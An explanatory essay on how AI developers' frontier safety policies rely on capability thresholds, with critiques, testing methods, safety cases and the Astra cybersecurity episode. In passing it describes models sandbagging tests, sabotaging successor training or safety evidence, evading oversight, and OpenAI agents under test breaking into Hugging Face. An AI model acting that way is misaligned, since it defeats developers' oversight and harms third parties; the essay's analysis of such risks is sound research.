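# Why AI companies base safety policies on capabilities instead of listed uses

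## Why the companies assess capabilities instead of listing uses

People can use one general-purpose AI model for almost any task involving text, images or code, such as drafting contracts, writing software, tutoring children or planning laboratory work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish a safety policy setting out how much protection such a model needs before release, and sometimes before it is finished. These policies depend mainly on what a model can do, and much less on what customers intend to do with it. For example, they consider whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computers without human guidance. Older safety practice starts with the intended use and works out the dangers from there, and engineers trained in it have objected that the companies' approach cannot show a model to be safe.

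### Starting from the use

Safety engineers begin with what a system is for and where it will run. According to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they usually then look for hazards, which are situations that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. They trace each hazard back to the faults that could produce it, down to a sticking valve or a dead resistor, and add controls, such as a backup part or a more rigorously built one, until the risk is acceptable. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines risk as the probability of the hazard multiplied by its severity, and explains that each protective function gets a limit on how often it may fail when needed.

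None of this can start without a statement of use and conditions. Makers of self-driving cars call theirs the operational design domain. It lists the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend the car to work, and might read "divided highways, in daylight, no snow". Engineers use it to work out which hazards to look for, since a child running out between parked cars is a serious concern on a residential street but hardly matters on a highway. They also use it to determine which tests count as evidence and where that evidence stops applying. As Khlaaf points out, a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

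The method, which can be called use enumeration, is to list in advance the uses and conditions a system is meant for and show that it is safe in them. Done well, this provides assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is safe enough, based on evidence that others can examine.

Such a list is harder to write for a large language model. Khlaaf's template for AI systems in general has seventeen headings under "application" alone, from conservation to law to defense, and she gives these only as examples. Each heading is also broader than a single use. "Human health" covers both rewording a leaflet for a patient and suggesting a drug dose, which have few hazards in common. The developer cannot work out the list from the model's design either, because the design determines how the model learns, not what it will learn, and customers adapt the model further after release. Khlaaf concluded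 that without an operational design domain, evaluating general models is "intractable" because of "the sheer number of applications". She proposed keeping the old method and repeating it for each intended use, but the companies chose to assess capabilities instead.

### The three policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the longest history. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic's online version history (2026) lists seven revisions from then through the end of May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on July 8. The policy covers catastrophic risk, which Anthropic illustrates with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It centers on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access and protection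 against theft of the model. The thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, especially AI research.

OpenAI published the first, provisional version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up its own improvement. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 18, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after a forthcoming model, Astra, came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites the breach, in which OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform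 for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. The company was still assessing the model under the Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and published version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The framework covers deliberate misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs), as well as risks from automated AI research and from models acting against their developers' intentions. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harms that are "significant but not severe".

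METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. NVIDIA, one of the exceptions, bases its risk categories on intended use as well as on capability and autonomy. Lawmakers have mostly favored the capability-based approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define tiers of risk "in terms of model capabilities", and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky popularized the term "if-then commitment" for the underlying form of these policies. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the company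 holds back until they are. Anthropic's policy was about a year old by then, so Karnofsky was generalizing from an existing practice.

### The reasoning behind the thresholds

None of the three companies explicitly argues that uses are too numerous to list. The argument has to be pieced together from their statements, and some of the links between those statements are inferred. It has four premises.

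1. Severe harms are few compared with uses. OpenAI states half of this outright: it believes that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison with uses is an inference, though it is hard to see what else would recommend the approach.

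2. Each severe harm requires certain abilities. Here Google is explicit. The company traces "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. OpenAI works from threat models, which are descriptions of who or what could cause a harm with a model, and by which steps. One of them concerns a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. The matching threshold is a model that gives such a person meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

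3. A company can test for those abilities before release. All three companies do so, and how well the tests work is a large subject of its own. In OpenAI's case the premise is partly true by selection. The company fully tracks an ability only if evaluations can measure it, and puts some others on a separate list for research. A dangerous ability that nobody can yet measure is therefore no counterexample to the premise, but it is still dangerous.

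4. A model that lacks the abilities cannot contribute much to the harm, whatever people use it for. Google comes close to saying this. A model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. OpenAI says it as history: up to April 2025, the company wrote, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. This is the inability argument, and it carries most of the weight. The clause "whatever people use it for" is again inference, but without it the company would be back to asking about uses.

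Together, the premises let a company rule out severe harms from a weak enough model without knowing anything about its customers. This leaves the company much less to investigate, and the logic seems sound, but it only works for ruling harms out. If a model does have a dangerous ability, that does not mean people will use it to cause harm, since most people who want help with virology are working on vaccines or studying for a degree.

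Once a model crosses a threshold, the companies also consider how it will be used. OpenAI works out how the harm could come about "in the proposed deployment". Google considers how widely it will release the model, because a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one. Anthropic's table of thresholds has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the entry on sabotage applies only to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. One of Google's thresholds for AI research is met when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates, which is more an event than an ability. "Capability-based" therefore fairly describes where the policies begin, but not everything in them.

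Companies can also rule out harm on the grounds that a model is incapable of it in fewer and fewer cases. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". By September OpenAI had a model above its top threshold for cybersecurity, so it could not use that argument to rule out cybersecurity harm from that model.

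Another problem, as Google's word "foreseeable" implies, is that the companies still rely on a list, now of the paths by which a model could do severe harm instead of the model's uses. This list is better because it is far shorter and experts can debate each entry. But someone still has to think of every path. If they miss a path to mass harm that requires lesser abilities than the listed ones, a model could be dangerous while staying below every threshold. The companies also disagree about what to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

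A model's abilities also depend partly on the tools and training people add to it. OpenAI provides for a new assessment when it lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releases its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or adds significant features. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. An assessment therefore holds "whatever its use" only as long as nobody gives the model better tools or training than the testers did.

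### The objection from context

Traditional safety engineers think assessing capabilities is the wrong place to start. They hold that risk comes from using a system in a particular setting, and a model being tested is not yet in use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may stumble into it, so the engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. The engineers could not choose between these controls from a test of the robot's strength and dexterity alone, however thorough.

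The three authors call traditional safety work "downstream" and the developers' work "upstream", because the developers deal with a model before anyone has built a product on it. They apply the lesson of the robot example to one of Google DeepMind's early thresholds, for models that can acquire resources and run more copies of themselves. Such a model might cause many kinds of harm, but it might also generate pictures of cats or search for biomarkers of cancer. In the downstream view, its benefit or risk "cannot be assessed except in the application context".

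Engineers sometimes analyze a part without a particular product in mind, and the automotive standard ISO 26262 allows this. McDermid and colleagues report that it goes badly even with simple parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Covering all the arrangements proved more complex than analyzing an actual design. If this kind of analysis is so hard for a motor, it looks hopeless for a language model. McDermid and colleagues also note that downstream targets for unsafe failures can be one in a million operations or lower, while attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards succeed at rates in the tens of percent. They add that whether this is unacceptable depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out.

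Khlaaf was writing in March 2023, six months before the first of the policies, so she was criticizing how AI systems in general were audited. She objected that an auditor who tests only a system's general properties never learns under what conditions it stops behaving as intended, and that objection applies to the policies too.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) criticizes an earlier Google DeepMind capability threshold, which covered a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context.) The paper argues that harm also requires a non-expert with hostile intentions and the resources to act on the model's advice. The model acts like a reference work or a search tool, and it "does not, on its own, have the capability of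 producing harm". On this view, the capability that the company attributes to the model depends partly on the society around it.

The same paper shows what a context-first analysis can find. Researchers had trained a system to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can injure the patient. The system recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients had made them in 3%. After the researchers altered the training to penalize abrupt changes, the system's rate fell to 8%. This was a narrow medical system, but a general-purpose model giving the same advice would raise the same problem, and no threshold for weapons or hacking would detect it.

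In the companies' defense, they never claimed that these policies cover every risk. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and points to its Usage Policy for other concerns. Google says its framework complements wider company practices that deal with other risks. OpenAI handles persuasion through rules on how its models should behave, bans on certain political uses and investigations of misuse. It seems to follow that a hospital building on one of these models must do its own hazard analysis, as it would for any other equipment, though the companies mostly leave this implicit.

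The case for assessing capabilities is strong when the concern is deliberate misuse. A car's operational design domain protects people because the maker can keep the car within it, or at least tell an honest driver what the limits are. Someone who wants to poison people will ignore a model's list of intended uses. Because the attacker chooses the context, what the model could do for the worst plausible user is a more relevant question than what it is for. The critics accept much of this. McDermid and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to what engineers call particular risks, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulics and fuel lines together. Habli and colleagues write that some capabilities are "concerning regardless of the specific context" and that developers should make sure, with high confidence, that models do not exhibit them.

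Their point about the non-expert also supports the opposing view, because a threshold that assumes a hostile amateur is not free of context. Google's current wording refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and "reference scenarios", which are somewhat like a small operational design domain written for an attacker instead of a driver. Google has assumed that context, though, and others may dispute it.

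The reply is less convincing for harms it leaves others to analyze. A hospital can analyze its own use only if it knows how the model tends to fail, and McDermid and colleagues say that upstream work would ideally provide this information. Their example is a driving system moved from French roads to German ones, which raises the questions of whether the signs differ and whether the same signs mean the same thing. Finding that a model cannot help build a weapon does not help answer such questions. Traditional analysis also depends on seeing inside the design, which these companies' customers generally cannot do.

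Both halves of the arrangement may also miss some severe harms. Suppose thousands of clinics and businesses rely on one model, and it makes the same ordinary mistake in all of them. The mistake involves no rare ability, so no threshold applies, and each customer sees only its own small share of the damage. Safety engineers call this common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues warn that systems built on the same underlying model could share its limitations. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude such a case, since the company tracks only harms that are felt at once or that nobody could feasibly remedy. The case is hypothetical, but the total damage could reach OpenAI's own figure for severe harm.

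## Choosing the dangerous capabilities and testing for them

A company that assesses capabilities has to decide which ones matter and at what level. It starts from a harm, works back to the ability a model would need to cause it, and sets that ability as a threshold. Then it tests the model. Both steps leave a lot to the company's judgement, and if the testers don't find the ability, the model may still have it.

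### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI publishes its criteria. It fully tracks an ability, which means testing for it before each major release and preparing safeguards, only if the risk is all of the following:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
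- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

A severe harm can be left off the list because the capability behind it is hard to measure. In 2025 OpenAI stopped fully tracking nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear attack would count as severe, but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material. OpenAI now lists these weapons for further research and still checks that its models refuse to help with them. Google kept them in the same category as chemical and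 biological weapons.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it enables a novice to make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for models that reach Critical.

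Google works back from foreseeable paths to severe harm and publishes no such checklist. A model reaches its Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough extra help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google does not quantify "severe", so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed this threshold as easily as they can with OpenAI's.

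The lower tier Google added in April 2026 has two Tracked Capability Levels so far. One covers the same weapons at a smaller scale of harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this second level when it can learn and use enough about its own deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no lower tier yet, though Google says it may add more.

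The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because if each model were compared with the previous year's, small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any one model seeming to add much. Anthropic's later date is slightly more permissive, since it excludes any help the 2023 models already gave.

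### The case of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk category. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could produce content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, saying that these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. This left persuasion to be handled by OpenAI's usage rules and misuse investigations.

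OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The most likely is severity, because the company defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election could cause few of these. Propaganda is also old, so it is debatable whether the risk is "net new", and it usually works slowly enough for people to respond.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with milder forms of persuasion, but argued that no "society-level response" could cope with a model that met the old Critical threshold. He wrote that a preparedness framework exists to track risks "long before they become problems". He seems right that OpenAI's reasons fit familiar persuasion better than the extreme kind its own threshold described. In biology, the company set thresholds for abilities its models did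 not yet have.

Google does track harmful manipulation. Its threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale. The threshold is exploratory, and Google expects that it may change substantially. Like OpenAI, Google says that such harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. But Google concludes only that the threshold does not justify very costly protection of the model's weights, while OpenAI cited society's role as a reason to handle the whole subject elsewhere.

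OpenAI has since brought the category back, though not in its Preparedness Framework. On May 28, 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets a far lower bar for harm, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI still has no capability tiers for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

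Whether a capability meets the criteria depends largely on how a company describes the harm. If persuasion means a flood of slanted posts, it probably fails the criteria that the harm be novel and irremediable. A model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything plausibly meets every criterion except measurability, because an experiment that tried to talk people into ruining themselves would be unethical. Two companies can therefore agree on most of the facts and still publish different lists of dangerous capabilities.

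### Thresholds that depend on use

Some thresholds in Anthropic's "capability or usage" table depend on more than a system's abilities. The threshold for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) also depends on how heavily people rely on the system and what it can access. It requires only "moderate" ability, which means enough independence and subterfuge that the system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

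Anthropic expects this entry to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Suppose a company uses one model both to draft advertisements and to review the code that trains the next model. The weights and test scores are the same in both jobs, but only the code review comes near the threshold. To apply the entry, Anthropic has to know where its models are used and what they can access, which is close to what traditional engineers ask for.

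Automated AI research is even harder to test for, and Anthropic admits that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for ninefold progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July to exclude AI help that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

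A threshold based on the pace of progress also risks giving warning only after the acceleration is well under way. Part of OpenAI's version, which the company calls a "lagging indicator," requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's wording covers doubling that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic judged the threshold met in November 2026 based on expected progress.

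### Drawing out what a model can do

For most other thresholds, the company tests the model directly. A plain question-and-answer test usually understates what a model can do. The model may refuse a dangerous question it could have answered, or fail at a task it could manage with a web browser, a code editor and time to work. Elicitation is the effort to make test results reflect what the model can actually do.

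When OpenAI tests a model, it tries to get as much out of the system as the attacker in its threat model could. It uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could.

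Testing then has two steps. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, which measure stand-ins for the real ability. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If the results warrant a closer look, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can ask for "deep dives," such as attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help, or studies in a real laboratory. If the automated scores stay low, the committee may decide without further testing that the model is below the threshold, so it is important that the automated tests err toward overestimating a model's ability.

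Google calls its tests early warning evaluations. For each Critical Capability Level, it sets an alert threshold slightly lower, to flag a model family that might reach the level before the next full assessment. For example, if assessments take place in March and September, a model just under the level in March could pass it by June after further training. The gap between the threshold and the level is the safety margin, and Google says it may test more often or lower the threshold if progress speeds up. It may also raise the threshold if a model triggers an alert but closer study shows it is still far from the level. This is reasonable if the test was too easy, but it also means that Google decides the outcome of the investigation that follows an alert.

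Eliciting a model's full capabilities in tests matters less when the developer is also the most determined user. Google argues that nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models, so its own experience is good evidence of how much they can help. The argument would not apply to biological weapons, because Google does not try to build them.

### From a clean test to an acceptable risk

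Google accepts the risk from a model below every threshold, on the grounds that such a model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. But OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. If OpenAI is right, a model that stays below a threshold in testing may still exceed it in use.

Part of the gap is statistical. Suppose testers give a model a dangerous task 100 times, independently, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all 100 attempts with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only success rates above roughly 3%. If the true rate were just below that, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes.

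How much that matters depends on the harm. In hacking, where software can often check whether an attack worked, 30 successes in 1,000 attempts could be a disaster. In biology, each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory, and a novice may not recognize the one correct protocol among the wrong ones. More testing also narrows this part of the gap. Testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out success rates above 0.1%, and about three million to meet the one-in-a-million targets that McDermid and colleagues describe in traditional engineering.

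Running more attempts doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the 3% limit applies only to the model as tested. A better prompt, a better tool or further training changes the success rate. The model might also hold back during the test. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real conditions, among the abilities it is still researching. It suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

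The inability argument is much stronger when the test is easier than the harm. A model that cannot troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure almost certainly cannot guide a novice through a whole weapons project, and no plausible improvement in prompting will change that. Passing the easy test proves much less. OpenAI recognizes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not necessarily mean it has. As models improve, they pass the easy tests one after another, leaving the company with harder tests that resemble the real harm more closely but whose results are more difficult to interpret.

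One cautious response is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company cannot rule it out. OpenAI says it has done this with some models, even without direct evidence that they had reached the threshold. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the first warning about Astra also used the wording "cannot rule out." The rule rightly requires evidence that a model is below the threshold, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat it as above.

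### Anthropic's retreat from fixed tests

In its first policy, Anthropic tried to settle such matters in advance, using numbers that outsiders could check. The policy specified evaluations, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, and required a 6x buffer, meaning roughly that a model should stay below the threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold.

They proved hard to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. Some tests had also left out simple elicitation methods that any competent attacker would try, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic nonetheless judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

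The policy Anthropic adopted that month dropped both the prespecified tests and the fixed numbers. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". The company now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. To do so, it had to work as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as likely adversaries would, and informally estimate how much further work might improve the model. Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

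Those are good reasons, since a precise buffer that nobody can measure offers little protection. But a reader could at least ask whether Anthropic had kept to a factor of six. The company has to interpret "sufficiently far" itself, when a finished model is waiting for release.

By February 2026 the test results had become difficult to interpret. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but said this conclusion depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose not to rely on them alone and also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although by its own account the threshold did not yet require one. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

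The inability argument has since become one part of a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It then makes seven more claims, including some about how the models tend to behave and whether other measures would limit the harm. Anthropic lists as one limitation that the covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

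## What a company must show once a model crosses a threshold

A model above a threshold has the ability that the harm requires, so its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The developer has to argue that attackers will not reach the ability, or that someone will catch them in time, and that the model will not cause the harm by itself. These are claims about safeguards, and testing a safeguard is different from testing an ability. OpenAI used to test its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, but in 2025 it dropped that approach as "flawed" without giving a reason. A likely reason is that capability tests ask for help openly, so a refusal shows only that the model refuses open requests, while an attacker will disguise the request or spread it over several conversations.

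### Three forms of argument

In February 2025, Google DeepMind adopted safety cases, long used in industries such as nuclear power, to address the risk of deliberate misuse. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires the case to show that severe risks "have been minimised to an acceptable level". The company develops the safeguards and the safety case together, and the model becomes generally available only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves the case. Taken literally, the rule leaves smaller releases, such as a trial with a few customers, to the company's discretion.

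That September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended the reviews to models that reach the advanced thresholds for AI research and are used at large scale inside Google. Such a model could do damage without being released to customers, because the company would probably build it into its own development work. Since April 2026, the safety case has supplemented an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Putting the assessment first matters somewhat because, unlike a safety case, it isn't written to support a particular conclusion.

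OpenAI's equivalent is the Safeguards Report. OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur in a given deployment. It matches each one to safeguards, decides how to measure whether they work, and sets a level they must reach. For example, a user might trick the model into helping with a biological attack. The safeguard is training the model to refuse, and the measure might be how often expert attackers succeed with a given amount of time and money. A banned user might also return under a new name, so the company could count how many accounts its own testers open before being detected. The report ends with the residual risk and any notable limitations.

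OpenAI makes a separate argument about the risk that a model acts harmfully without a malicious user. OpenAI may claim that the model has good values, that it follows instructions that rule out the harm, that people and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need. It may also claim that the model cannot carry out long tasks by itself, which is a narrower version of the inability argument.

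OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers but doesn't specify numerically how unlikely that harm must become. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient each time.

Anthropic used to attach fixed lists of controls to numbered safety levels. It came to see these lists as "overly rigid", and its 2026 policy calls for a "strong argument" instead. The company makes this argument in Risk Reports, which it publishes every few months. They describe what its models can do, how that could lead to catastrophe and which safeguards are meant to prevent it, and they assess the overall risk. The August report, for example, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Arguments adapt best to new kinds of evidence, but readers have to weigh them as a whole instead of checking a list of controls item by item.

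All three companies approve their own arguments. At Google, a governance body does this. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They had to inform the board before a release.

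OpenAI has since proposed a stronger check for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company wants these structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for its weak points and write a dissent. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then veto the run. These reviewers all work for OpenAI, but a single veto is much harder to override than advice.

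### How uses come back

Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety cases as concerning deployment "in a given context". A company that writes one therefore has to describe the context of deployment, which it could skip when testing the model's capabilities.

The clearest example is what OpenAI calls trust-based access, where the company claims that the people who get the model "will not use it in a way" that poses the severe risk. To support that claim, it may check customers' identities, write usage rules for particular groups, or release the model to a few people and gradually add more. Monitoring raises the same issue, because someone must write down how forbidden uses differ from permitted ones before a monitor can tell them apart.

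In cybersecurity, it is hard to tell from a request whether the user wants to defend a system or attack it. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both ask for a working attack on the same software, one to test a repair and the other to break in. OpenAI therefore offered different levels of access to Astra, the model that crossed its top cybersecurity threshold. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates a flaw by using it). A small group of testers got more access, and a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. The model also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

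These levels somewhat resemble the operational design domain of a self-driving car. Each level specifies who may use which abilities and for what, and the company tries to keep the model within those limits. OpenAI still has not listed everything people do with Astra, and it does not need to distinguish contract drafting from poetry. Because it assesses capabilities first, it has to decide which uses to allow only afterward, and only in the areas where the model is dangerous.

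OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a flagged action and continue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the task stops when software calls the model directly. Businesses whose work has nothing to do with cybersecurity may therefore have to plan for interruptions.

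### From "safe enough" to "adds little"

The argument can also depend on marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to what other available models already pose. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

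Suppose a company decides that its model may cause at most a 1-in-10,000 (0.01%) chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. A rival then releases an unprotected model, which raises the worldwide chance to 1%. If the first company now loosens its safeguards and raises the total to 1.02%, it has added twice its original limit, but it can still truthfully say that it added only a fiftieth of the existing risk. The company is no longer claiming that its model is safe enough, only that it adds little risk, which can be true even when the world is not safe. Ten companies reasoning this way would together add 0.2 percentage points, twenty times the first company's original limit.

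The reasoning is partly convincing for misuse. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a refusal from the second-best model may achieve little if the best one lacks safeguards. The reasoning is much less convincing when the worry is a model acting on its own. A rival's dangerous model does not make a company's own model any safer, and the risks from the two largely add up. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between these cases.

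The adjustment clause also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's biological threshold. The threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, while the clause compares safeguards with what competitors are doing now. Competitors' deployments can also affect safeguards without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to announce an adjustment doesn't cover that routine judgment, only adjustments made under the clause.

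Google DeepMind wrote that the social value of one company's measures to protect model weights from theft falls significantly if other companies do not adopt them. This supports common standards, but a company could also use it as an excuse for not going first. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a clause much like OpenAI's, under which the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This is more candid than making a promise it might not keep, but it means the safeguards Anthropic commits to can differ from those it considers adequate.

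### Astra and the instruction to halt

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reaches Critical in any of the three capabilities it tracks, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The instruction was still in force in 2026 because OpenAI kept using the framework alongside the new document it wrote for legal compliance. Astra was the first model to test the instruction.

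- August 7: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model's actions in all uses with tools.
- August 18: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so were a significant number of Astra workloads.
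- August 28: OpenAI restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements.
- September 1: OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
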